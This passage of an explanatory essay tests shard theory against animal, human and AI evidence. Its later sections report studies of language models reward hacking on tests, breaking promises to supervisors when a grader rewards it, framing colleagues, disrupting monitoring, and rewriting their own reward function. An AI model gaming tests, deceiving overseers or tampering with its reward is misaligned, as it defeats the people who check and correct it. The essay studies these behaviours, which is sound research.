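In a more natural test, reported in *The Pull of the Past* (2011), David Neal and colleagues gave cinemagoers fresh or week-old popcorn. People who often ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, although they disliked the stale popcorn. In a meeting room, even people with this habit ate less when the popcorn was stale. Shard theory would predict this if years of eating popcorn at the cinema had built an influence that only such a setting activates. However, the study was small and tested only one snack.

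Later laboratory work has also had some success in producing habits in people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a phone app that people used in their daily lives. Longer training made them less sensitive to a loss in the reward's value, but those who used the app most, and so received the most training and rewards, were more likely to stay flexible. A theory in which reward simply strengthens a habit would predict the opposite. Perhaps these people thought more about what they were doing.

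Researchers also disagree about how to recognise a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that people can appear to act from habit because the experimenter has not made the outcome unpleasant enough. Someone who is full of crisps but would still enjoy another has a reason to keep pressing. Experimenters can also change the rules so that pressing prevents a reward, but Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, found that this did not reveal habits either.

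Habits and deliberate choices may come from the same learning process. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, trained an artificial agent to maximise the following quantity:

reward − λ × (complexity of its default behaviour + departures from that default)

The number λ sets the size of the penalty for complexity and for departures from the default. The agent had two networks, one that supplied the default and one that could override it. The researchers trained it to go to whichever of two places a signal indicated, and the signal indicated one place more often. The complete agent followed the signal. When the researchers disabled the network that could override the default, the agent ignored the signal and always went to the more common place. This suggests how a brain could have both simple habits and flexible plans without evolving a separate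 learning rule for each. Because this was a simulation, it only shows that such an arrangement can work.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) provides the strongest evidence that innate circuits continue to evaluate stimuli. The experiment used 12 rats that had never lacked salt. After one metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever came before sugar water, and a third came before nothing. The rats gaped in disgust at the salt water and soon turned away whenever its lever appeared. Some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

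After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that make the body react as if it badly needs salt. The next day, they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds they were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it over ten times more than on any previous day. They were no keener on the sugar lever than before, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing.

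The rats had not yet tasted salt while their bodies were short of it. When they did, later that day, they showed about 40 times as many signs of enjoyment as before. When they could drink a weaker salt solution freely, they drank about 21 millilitres, compared with less than 3 normally. Several days later, when their bodies had enough salt again, the lever attracted them much less.

This is hard to explain by past reinforcement alone, because every experience the rats had with the lever had ended in disgust. Shard theory counts bodily states as part of the context, so it allows a shard that is active only when a rat needs salt. But past rewards could not have built such a shard, because these rats had never needed salt. The prediction-error rule has the same problem, since it would give the lever a negative forecast that could rise only after the rat had tasted salt and found it good.

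Making reward depend on the body's needs does not solve the problem by itself. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* adds a measure of need to an ordinary reinforcement learner, which helps explain how dopamine cells respond to the taste of salt. But a rat that has not tasted salt since the need began has not yet received any extra reward for it.

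Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, instead let the need change the lever's pull directly. Leaving out rewards further in the future, the formula is:

pull = learned value + log κ

Here κ represents the animal's current state, and it equals 1 when nothing has changed since training. Suppose the lever has a learned value of −2. Since log 1 is 0, its pull is also −2, and the rat stays away. If the drugs raise κ to 150, log κ is about 5 and the pull becomes +3. Multiplying the learned value by κ could not produce this reversal, because −2 times any positive number is negative. The formula describes the reversal but doesn't explain why the need for salt affects only the salt lever. For the effect to be that specific, the rat must have learned that this lever means salt.

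In Byrnes's account, a predictor learns during training to signal that salt is coming whenever the lever appears. An innate circuit, shaped by evolution, responds to that signal with disgust when the rat's body has enough salt and with attraction when it does not.

Byrnes also suggests why thirsty rats did not press for sugar water. The salt lever appeared for about eight seconds and the salt followed immediately, whereas rats that pressed for sugar water had to walk to the drink and open a flap. He thinks predictions about bodily events fade over a few seconds or steps, while a more general sense that something is worth doing can spread back much further. This fits Balleine's experiments with two actions. It might also explain why the thought of a party next month can motivate someone to book a train ticket without making their heart race.

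Shard theorists could reasonably reply that salt is a special case because animals die without it. Salt also has its own taste receptors, and shard theory already allows simple innate reactions to sensory input. With this reply, they can keep the theory's account of honesty or friendship, but they must give up the claim that all wanting traces back to past reinforcement. If Byrnes is right that the innate circuits mainly affect what is about to happen, distant goals would still depend largely on past experience.

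Twelve rats is a small sample, but other experiments support the same conclusion. In earlier studies, rats that lacked salt drank a bitter or sour liquid that experimenters had once mixed with salt, even though it no longer contained any.

### Options learned among poor alternatives

The salt experiment shows how a present need can change what an animal wants. Experiments by Stefano Palminteri, Sophie Bavard and colleagues show how past circumstances can keep affecting people's choices. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2021), Bavard, Aldo Rustichini and Palminteri had about 800 people learn which symbol in each pair earned more points. Some pairs gave 10 points or nothing, and others gave 1 point or nothing. Later, participants chose between symbols from different pairs.

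The participants seem to have judged each payment partly by what else they could have received in that pair. A simple way to describe this is to rescale every payment:

relative reward = (points received − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Winning 10 points when the possible outcomes are 10 and 0 gives a relative reward of 1, and so does winning 1 point when the possible outcomes are 1 and 0. The table shows what someone who learned only relative rewards would remember.

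| Symbol | Learned beside | Chance of winning | Prize | Average points | Average relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 75% | 10 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| B | A | 25% | 10 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| C | D | 75% | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| D | C | 25% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Such a person would prefer C to B, since 0.75 is more than 0.25. But choosing C 100 times would earn about 75 points, while choosing B 100 times would earn about 250. Participants did tend to make this mistake. C had usually won in its pair and B had usually lost, and participants carried those impressions into a choice where they no longer applied.

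Rescaling also lets people learn about small rewards as easily as about large ones, because it makes the difference between C and D as large as the difference between A and B.

These results support the idea that what people want depends on the circumstances in which they learned to want it. Someone who calculated the average payments when choosing would pick B. The results are also hard to reconcile with a theory in which fixed circuits determine reward, because people valued the same number of points more or less depending on the alternatives.

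Gaia Molinaro and Anne Collins explain the results differently in *Intrinsic Rewards Explain Context-Sensitive Valuation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They propose that people reward themselves for reaching a goal, such as getting the best available outcome, and that this internal reward is added to the points. As a simplified example, suppose a participant gives herself 1 for winning the prize and 0 otherwise, counts 10 points as 1 and 1 point as 0.1, and gives the goal and the points equal weight. The average reward for each symbol is then:

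B: 0.25 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.25

C: 0.75 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.41

She prefers C again, although she has not rescaled anything. Across seven studies, Molinaro and Collins found that their model matched people's choices at least as well as rescaling did.

The explanations predict different results when people choose among three options instead of two. If the possible payments are 0, 5 and 10, rescaling puts the 5 halfway between the others, but someone who cares only about getting the best would treat it as a failure. Bavard and Palminteri (2023) found that people valued middle options less than simple rescaling predicts. This is what Molinaro and Collins would expect, but it does not settle the matter, because Bavard and Palminteri could also account for it with a nonlinear scale.

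If Molinaro and Collins are right, a person's goals help determine what counts as a reward, so rewards cannot fully explain where goals come from. In these experiments, the goal probably came from the instructions. Outside the laboratory, a girl might pick up the goal of being top of her class from her friends, and good marks would then reward whatever she did to get them. Shard theorists could reply that she learned to want such goals through earlier rewards, but the experiments don't test this.

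### What dopamine teaches

Shard theory needs a signal in the brain that strengthens whatever led to a reward, and dopamine is the usual candidate. Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications*, call the link between dopamine and the reward prediction error perhaps the most influential connection between reinforcement learning and the brain. Dopamine cells fire strongly when food arrives unexpectedly. Once an animal has learned that a light predicts the food, they fire when the light appears instead, and their activity dips if the food doesn't come. If this signal trains the rest of the brain, unexpected rewards could build values roughly as Pope and Turner suppose.

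Kent Berridge has long argued that dopamine makes rewards and their cues attractive. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) reviewed earlier research and studied rats that had lost most of their dopamine. They concluded that dopamine has this role but is not needed for enjoying rewards or for learning to predict them. On this view, a burst of dopamine mainly affects what an animal wants now.

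The salt experiment gives this some support. In separate rats, the salt lever and the need for salt together greatly increased activity in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region that receives much of the dopamine. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in that region did not reduce rats' appetite for salt. Dopamine may therefore be unnecessary for some kinds of wanting.

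Huijeong Jeong and colleagues challenged the prediction-error theory itself in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Release Conveys Causal Associations* (2022). They propose that when something important happens, the brain looks back to find what caused it. An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from looking forward. Suppose a bell rings 40 times a day, a child gets 10 sweets a day, and a bell comes just before 8 of them. Looking back from a sweet, she finds a bell 80 percent of the time. Looking forward from a bell, she can expect a sweet only 20 percent of the time. She can work out one figure from the other:

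chance of a sweet after a bell = 0.8 × 10 / 40 = 0.2

In one test, Jeong and colleagues gave mice drops of sugar water at random times. They argued that if dopamine signals prediction errors, the dopamine response to each drop should shrink as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the response grew.

Lechen Qian and colleagues (2025) defended the older theory in *Prospective Contingency Explains Behavior and Dopamine Signals during Associative Learning*. They gave mice extra rewards between trials. The mice's dopamine response to the original cue fell when nothing signalled the extra rewards, but not when another cue announced them. A prediction-error model predicted this pattern, provided it represented the waiting time between trials realistically, while Jeong's model did not. The dispute is partly about how mice understand their situation, which nobody can observe directly.

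If Jeong and colleagues are right, reward still helps select what an animal learns about, but the immediate result is knowledge about causes. A child might learn that bells bring sweets, but something else would have to make her want to hear bells. Shard theorists would then have to explain how that knowledge comes to influence decisions.

Another kind of dopamine signal may strengthen actions without any reward. In *Dopaminergic Action Prediction Errors Serve as a Value-Free Teaching Signal* (2025), Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues trained mice to go left or right depending on the pitch of a sound. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine signalled how unexpected the mouse's own movement was. The following rule captures the idea:

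change in habit strength = step size × (1 − habit strength)

Habit strength grows each time the mouse makes the movement after the sound, whether or not it gets a reward. With a step size of 0.1, habit strength rises from 0 to 0.1 after one repetition and to about 0.65 after ten. When the researchers artificially increased this dopamine signal, the mice became more likely to repeat the movement they had been making. However, their simulations and experiments indicated that an animal cannot learn from this signal which movement brings reward. It has to learn that first from a reward prediction error, and repetition then makes the behaviour stable.

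This would require only a modest change to shard theory. Reward could start a shard, but the shard might then grow stronger each time it affected behaviour, even after the rewards had stopped. A man who first went to church because of his friends might keep going long after they had moved away. Past rewards would then be harder to infer from present habits, since a strong habit might come more from repetition than from reward.

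### Pigeons that don't give up

Pope and Turner suspect that many human biases are side effects of how people learn. They acknowledge that pigeons, like people, can be influenced by sunk costs, which seems to count against their view. A person who sits through a boring film because she has paid for the ticket is influenced by a sunk cost. If people do this because others have praised them for finishing what they start, we would not expect pigeons to do it.

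Anton Navarro and Edmund Fantino tested pigeons in *The Sunk Cost Effect in Pigeons and Humans* (2005). A pigeon had to peck a key for food, and the number of pecks required varied at random. It was 10 on half of the trials, 40 on a quarter, 80 on an eighth and 160 on the rest. The pigeon could peck another key to abandon the trial and start a new one.

If 10 pecks have brought no food, the pigeon still needs 30, 70 or 150 more, with probabilities of a half, a quarter and a quarter. On average, this is:

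0.5 × 30 + 0.25 × 70 + 0.25 × 150 = 70 pecks

A pigeon that always gives up after 10 pecks gets food on half of its trials, so it needs only 20 pecks per meal on average. Giving up is the better strategy, but most pigeons usually kept pecking. When the key changed in appearance after 10 pecks without food, most of them learned to give up and start again.

This result counts against explaining sunk costs only by human upbringing, but it fits shard theory's broader idea that biases come from reward learning. Pecking always brought food in the end, and the food always came straight after a peck on the food key, never straight after a peck on the other key. Crude credit assignment would therefore strengthen persistence much more than giving up. The change in the key's appearance gave the pigeons a distinct context in which they could learn to do something else.

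### From food and points to human ideals

Most of these experiments use food and drink, which innate circuits can easily keep evaluating because the body has sensors for them. The body has no sensors for honesty or justice, though the social circuits Byrnes proposes might serve a similar function. To test this, researchers would need to switch such a circuit on or off, as the salt injections did, and then measure what people care about.

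Ideals are also hard to devalue. An experimenter can feed someone crisps until she wants no more, but has no comparable way to give her too much fairness. If she learns that a charity wastes its money, she may stop donating but still care about hungry people as much as before, because she has changed her mind only about a means of helping them.

The experiments with points last about an hour, and participants probably forget the symbols soon afterwards, whereas the values that Schwartz measures stay fairly stable for years. The experiments also measure what people choose, and people can choose things they would rather not want. Pope distinguishes values from other tendencies partly by whether people endorse them, and rats can't report whether they endorse their attraction to a lever associated with salt.

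People sometimes act on ideals that conflict with the needs these experiments manipulate, such as hunger. In 1981, ten Irish republican prisoners starved themselves to death over demands that included the right to wear their own clothes. Experiments on hungry rats do not explain how a political cause came to matter more to these men than eating.

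## Whether training by reward produces one goal, several goals or pursuit of reward

Shard theorists treat trained artificial neural networks as evidence about values because researchers can study them in ways they can't study a person. They can record every reward a network receives, and they can edit one of the circuits those rewards built and see how its behavior changes. Like the cortex in shard theory, such a network starts out close to random, and reward then adjusts its connections.

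Results from experiments on networks may not apply to people, because networks have no hunger, bodies or childhoods. A programmer often rewards a network for a single task, whereas Byrnes thinks people have dozens of drives that keep reacting to their thoughts. Chan points out that shard theory could be true of AI systems and false of people, because AI systems start out closer to blank slates. Experiments on networks can therefore show what reward learning can produce by itself, but not how much it contributed to human values.

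Reward learning could leave a system with one goal, with several goals that different situations activate, or with the goal of getting reward.

### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that an agent trained by reward will usually not make reward its main goal. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. For example, such an agent would rather get the reward for eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza and get no reward.

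Turner's reasoning is the same as for the baby's juice shard, which formed around juice because the baby had no thoughts about reward that learning could strengthen. An adult who thinks about how rewarding a pizza will be could come to care more about reward, and Turner accepts that this happens to some extent. He even guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. He doubts that pleasure and the reward signal are the same thing, but if they are closely related, his guess fits poorly with the claim that people mainly want the things themselves rather than reward.

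Turner also imagines someone who trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Later the robot works out what the button does. Turner sees no reason for the robot to press the button itself, because past rewards strengthened its tendencies to recognise rubbish and pick it up. The robot even has a reason not to press the button, like the woman whose juice shard pushes her away from the wire.

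But the robot might learn early on to pick up rubbish because doing so brings reward. Turner answers by imagining that the training takes place in a blue room. Nobody expects the robot to tidy up for the sake of blue walls, so he asks why anyone expects it to do so for the sake of reward. This comparison works only while training stays in the blue room, because in other rooms tidying still brings reward but no longer goes with blue walls.

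### Chan's reply

Chan's reply depends on a similar difference. Training strengthens whatever raises reward, so it seems to favour systems that pursue reward. Turner thinks this proves little. Natural selection favoured creatures that spread their genes, but most people do not make that their goal. And if the goal in a training task is also the only red object, training favours a system that seeks red objects as much as one that seeks reward. Chan accepts that systems do not always pursue reward, but argues that as training covers more kinds of task, fewer features like redness match reward perfectly, until pursuing reward directly works best.

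A simplified example with invented numbers shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose 1,000 different goals would each earn full reward on a first task, and each has an independent one-half chance of also earning full reward on any further kind of task. After k further kinds, the expected number of goals left is:

1,000 × 0.5ᵏ

This leaves about 31 goals after five further kinds of task and about one after ten. Pursuit of reward remains after each one, provided the system can work out what earns reward.

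However, the calculation considers only single goals that cover every task. A system could also earn full reward with many separate tendencies, such as fetching balls in gardens and finding rhymes when someone asks for a poem. Turner acknowledges in his essay that varied training might still favour reward-focused thinking, because every task could strengthen it, while a specialised tendency gains strength only from its own task. He replies that training equally favours systems that simply do the rewarded activities.

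A goal such as "do what the person asked" would also fit every task if the scoring were perfect. Pursuing reward earns more than this goal only when the scoring is wrong, for example when a faulty test rejects a correct program. Chan's argument is therefore strongest for systems trained on many tasks with flawed scoring.

### Exploration and convergence

Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. One of them, value iteration, keeps a forecast V for every state and repeatedly updates it:

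V(state) = the highest value of r + γV(next state) among the available actions

Turner's example is a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world. Suppose the drug gives a reward of 1,000 and is 20 days away, staying at home gives 5 a day, and the discount factor γ is 0.9 per day. Staying at home forever is worth 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50. The drug's discounted value from home is 1,000 × 0.9²⁰, or about 122. After enough updates, the algorithm trains the learner to travel across the world and take it.

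The proof requires the algorithm to consider every option. Learners that have to discover rewards for themselves would need to try every option, and a robot that did so would soon destroy itself. Turner concludes that the theorems do not apply to such learners. Byrnes makes a related point in a reply to Chan. He says he avoids cocaine because he can foresee becoming addicted, and that an AI system might likewise learn to avoid experiences that would make it pursue reward.

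Turner adds that training cannot strengthen behaviour that never occurs. Wolves with sniper rifles would have a huge advantage, but no series of mutations leads to a rifle. Similarly, a video game might have a glitch worth a million points that takes 300 exact actions in a row. A system that picks at random from ten actions at each step has a 1 in 10³⁰⁰ chance of finding it on any one attempt.

Chan expects several existing methods, including learning to predict large amounts of data and copying people, to solve many of these exploration problems. This is a good reply for language models, because a model trained on text that describes a glitch does not need to find it by chance.

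In 2023 Turner added a note saying that his essay was about "model-free policy gradient" methods. These directly adjust a system's tendencies to act, without a model of what its actions will lead to. This limits what the essay implies about people, who also choose actions by predicting the outcomes and judging their value. Someone who chooses between holidays by imagining how enjoyable each would be seems closer to pursuing reward than the robot with the rubbish.

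### A mouse that sometimes ignores the cheese

Goal misgeneralization happens when a trained system, in new situations, competently pursues a goal other than the one its training was meant to teach. In a well-known example, Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) rewarded a game-playing network for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the network often ran past it to the end.

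Langosco and colleagues also trained a network to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined what decided between the two. Turner was one of the researchers. They took about 5,000 new mazes in which the mouse reached a fork and had to choose between the cheese and the corner, and tried to predict its choice from three distances:

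- the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese

A logistic regression on these three distances predicted the choice correctly in 82.4 percent of mazes on average. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4 percent, so the regression made a little over a third fewer errors.

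One fixed ranking of outcomes could produce part of this pattern. A mouse that liked both the cheese and the corner but disliked walking would also choose the cheese when it was only a few steps away. But the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese predicted the choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. Cheese just behind a wall can be close in a straight line but many steps away, so a dislike of walking does not explain the effect of straight-line distance. That effect fits shard theory better, because the sight of nearby cheese could activate a tendency to approach it.

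### Finding the cheese inside the network

Mini and colleagues then examined the activity inside the network. About halfway through the network, this activity forms 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that works a little like a blurry map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, activity was strongest where the cheese was.

To test whether these channels affected the mouse's behaviour, the researchers ran the network on one maze but replaced the activity in the 11 channels with activity from another. If the channels mainly carry the cheese's location, the swap should affect behaviour when the cheese is somewhere else in the second maze and have little effect when it is in the same place. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the fork in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was elsewhere and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The 11 percent suggests that the channels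 also carry some other information about the maze.

The researchers could also redirect the mouse by setting a single point in one channel to a high value. The mouse then often went to the matching part of the maze as if the cheese were there, although this worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better than changing one, but moving the cheese itself worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's location.

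The study is good evidence that reward alone can build more than one goal in a network and that the situation affects which one it pursues. It is weaker evidence that the goals are separate parts of the network, since the researchers found circuits for the cheese but no matching circuits for the corner. It also provides little evidence about whether networks pursue reward itself. This network saw only a picture of the maze, so it could seek reward only by going to places where reward had come before.

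The result might also depend on the kind of learner. The network may have been too simple to form one consistent goal, although Turner notes that a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer also learned to reach the cheese in training. A critic predicted that Dreamer, a learner that builds a world model, would do much better, and offered even odds that it would get the cheese in more than 90 percent of test mazes. The original network got it in about 70 percent. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by such a result. In a discussion of the LessWrong essay *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, he said he might take the bet, but nobody seems to have run the experiment.

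The critic could be right, because in training the reward came exactly when the mouse reached the cheese, while the corner was only an approximate guide to where that would happen. A learner that predicts rewards precisely should distinguish the two. If Dreamer always went for the cheese, that would suggest that better learners form fewer competing goals. But it would not show that Dreamer was pursuing reward, because reaching the cheese would still bring the reward.

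### Reward hacking in language models

Unlike the maze network, language models learn to predict human text before reinforcement learning begins, so they already have concepts of rewards, tests and cheating. They also often engage in "reward hacking", getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a model asked to write a working program might instead write one that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers.

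Reward hacking does not always mean that a model is pursuing reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned to add a command for skipping difficult tests. The model could do this out of habit, without reasoning about how it is scored. Conversely, a model that pursues only a high score may behave well if good behaviour scores highest.

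Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, tested whether a model could learn to hack from training that contained no successful hacks. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini programming problems, each with one incorrect test. A program could pass every test only by treating the incorrect one as a special case. When the instructions encouraged this, the model did it 28 percent of the time.

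The researchers kept only the honest answers, removed the encouragement from the instructions and trained the model on the result. The model then hacked more than it had before training. When they left the encouragement in, the same kind of training reduced hacking.

The likely explanation is that training reinforced the reasoning the model wrote before each answer, as well as the answer itself. Every answer was honest, but half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, and in about a third the model said it intended to pass them. Models that already hacked a lot, such as GPT-4.1, hacked less after training on these answers, but still more than after ordinary training.

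This supports the idea that values depend on which thoughts are active when reinforcement arrives. A model that had learned only to give the kind of final answer its training favoured would have become more honest. However, the researchers did not use a reward signal. They trained the model to reproduce selected text that included the suspicious reasoning. To show that training also strengthens thoughts that nobody writes down, they would have to train on the answers alone. They also tested only one kind of programming task.

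### How cheating spreads

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reported that language models that learned to hack programming tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with four models with public weights, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

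In one version, the instructions described possible hacks but asked the models not to use them. All four models learned to hack anyway under most training settings. In another version, the models learned about the hacks from roughly 70,000 invented articles and other documents before reinforcement learning began. The two Olmo models then learned to hack, but the two GPT-OSS models did not. The table shows how often the Olmo models misbehaved afterwards. The two runs of each model used the same procedure but different random seeds.

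| Model and run | Average over all tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Some of this misbehaviour did not come from hacking. The invented documents made the larger Olmo model misbehave more even before it had received any reward. The smaller model also misbehaved slightly more after the same reinforcement learning with the hacks disabled.

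Pursuit of reward does not easily explain why a model that cheats on programming tests would frame a colleague, unless it expects a reward for that too. A narrow habit of fooling tests does not explain it either, so perhaps training strengthened something more general, such as a tendency to deceive. The theory of appropriateness suggests another explanation. If a model acts by predicting what someone like itself would do, a history of cheating may lead it to predict more bad behaviour. The differences between runs also fit many shard theorists' view that small accidents during training can affect which values form.

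If the model's view of its own cheating matters, changing that view should stop the spread. Other researchers have had some success with instructions during training that present hacking as acceptable. But in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers first trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour, and this did not prevent the spread. Shard theory offers a possible reason. An instruction is part of the context whenever the model gets a reward, while a belief learned from the earlier documents may not be active then. The studies also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

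### Models that attend to the grader

The best evidence for pursuit of reward comes from models that reason about how they are scored. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines this reasoning in OpenAI's o3 and newer models. According to OpenAI, it became more common during reinforcement learning meant to improve the models' abilities, and it appeared in games as well as in tests of ability and good behaviour.

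A model can mention a grader without acting to please it, so Højmark and colleagues looked for a difference in behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), they trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool they needed to finish their task.

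The researchers used versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, none of which had received safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version usually did what it believed the grader rewarded, even when it believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. In harmless choices of programming style, the models also increasingly followed the grader rather than users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European regulation as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two of the others instead, the models' preference changed much less.

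Højmark and colleagues also tested an open model before and after other researchers had trained it to hack. On one choice of style, the model's beliefs about the grader shifted its choices by an average of 33 percentage points before this training and 86 after. This suggests that learning to hack can make a model's choices depend more on the grader in general, though a second model that had learned to hack changed far less.

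These results favour Chan's prediction over Turner's original argument, because o3 became more responsive to the grader as reinforcement learning continued. But they do not show that o3 is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. In the promise test, the model could earn reward only by finishing the task or keeping its promise, so it never had to choose between reward and all other goals. In one example that comes closer, a user asked a late version of o3 for an odd number, but a stray note in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. The researchers chose this example by hand, so it does not show how often this happens.

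Attempts to change the reward signal itself are much rarer. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, then gave it the chance to rewrite its own reward function. It did so in far less than 1 percent of trials. Turner still predicts that standard reinforcement learning will not produce a system that both reliably prefers reward to completing its tasks and tampers with the signal.

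Even a strong concern for the grader might be one shard among others. Højmark and colleagues note that a model could try to satisfy the user in ordinary conversation but think about graders when a task resembles its training. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critical essay on LessWrong, interprets some of this behaviour as an overpowering urge, because Anthropic's Claude Opus did not act as if it were pursuing a goal such as satisfying the user. The experiment with o3 counts against a fixed urge to finish tasks, because changing the model's beliefs about the grader changed what it did. It does not rule out a learned tendency to do whatever a grader seems to want in situations like those in training.

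Turner now accepts that reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward more easily in language models than he assumed in 2022, because these models have learned the concept of reward before they receive any. Babies haven't learned it, so the results with o3 are poor evidence about how a child comes to love her father or apple juice. They may be more relevant to schoolchildren, who soon learn what marks are. A girl who gets good marks in ten subjects by working out what each teacher likes may come to care more about marks than about history or physics.

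## Whether situational values merge into one consistent set of preferences

According to the fourth account of human values, people may start out with many situational influences, but the more capable and reflective they are, the more they act as if they had a single utility function, which gives every outcome one number. Something similar happens on a smaller scale when a schoolgirl comes to care mainly about marks and has one goal instead of the ten separate interests she might have had. The main argument for this account is that inconsistent preferences put people at a disadvantage.

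### The money pump

Suppose a woman prefers a novel to a record, the record to a board game, and the board game to the novel. She owns the novel and will pay £1 to swap anything she has for something she prefers. A trader offers her the board game for the novel and £1, then the record for the board game and £1, and finally the novel for the record and £1. She accepts each offer and ends up with the novel she started with, £3 poorer, and the trader can begin again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

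Situational values can be just as costly without any cycle. Every January a man thinks about his health and pays £60 to join a gym, then in February he is tired and pays £20 to cancel. His preferences are consistent within each month, but he loses £80 a year and gets hardly any exercise. If he decided once how much exercise is worth to him, he would either go to the gym or save the money.

This gives a capable, reflective agent a reason to become more consistent. It can predict its losses, trace them to a conflict between two of its preferences and settle the conflict. If it keeps doing this until its preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, it will choose as if it were maximising expected utility.

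The pressure toward consistency is often weak in practice. Few traders look for people with cyclical preferences, and someone who notices the trick can refuse the third swap without settling her preferences about anything else. Working out a consistent ranking also takes time, and avoiding an occasional mistake may not be worth it. The argument is therefore most convincing where stakes are high and the same loss recurs.

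### Preferences with gaps

The completeness axiom requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. A woman choosing between a teaching job and a place in an orchestra may neither prefer one nor be indifferent. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 a year for teaching would make her prefer it. If she still can't decide with the extra £100, her preferences are incomplete.

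Such a gap might seem to expose her to a money pump too. She starts with the better-paid teaching job and swaps it for the orchestra, since she doesn't prefer either. Later she swaps the orchestra for the same teaching job without the extra £100, which leaves her worse off than when she started.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) replies in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* that she can avoid this loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up the better-paid job, she would refuse the worse-paid version of it. She keeps the gap in her preferences and loses nothing, so the threat of such losses does not prove that a capable agent must have a utility function.

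In a related argument, *Why Subagents?* (2019) by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth models an agent as a committee whose members each have a utility function and can each veto a trade. The committee makes a trade only if at least one member gains and nobody loses. No series of such trades can lead back to the starting point, because at least one member would be better off. Yet the committee has no single utility function, since it cannot rank two options when its members disagree.

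In 2023, however, Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that such a committee has a reason to give up its vetoes. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a woman cares about her career and her family, and her employer is equally likely to make either of two offers.

| Offer | Effect on career | Effect on family |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion abroad | +3 | −1 |
| Shorter working week | −1 | +3 |

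If each concern has a veto, she turns down both offers and gains nothing. If she commits beforehand to accepting whichever offer comes, each concern gains 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 on average. She then acts as though she were adding the two effects and accepting any offer with a positive total, as an agent with one utility function would.

This is a good argument about values that are all present when someone makes the bargain, but shards might not all be present. If the man at the pond has a shard that activates only when he sees a suffering child, it has no influence when he plans his finances at his desk. The plan would reflect what he cares about at that moment.

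### Finding a simpler value behind several others

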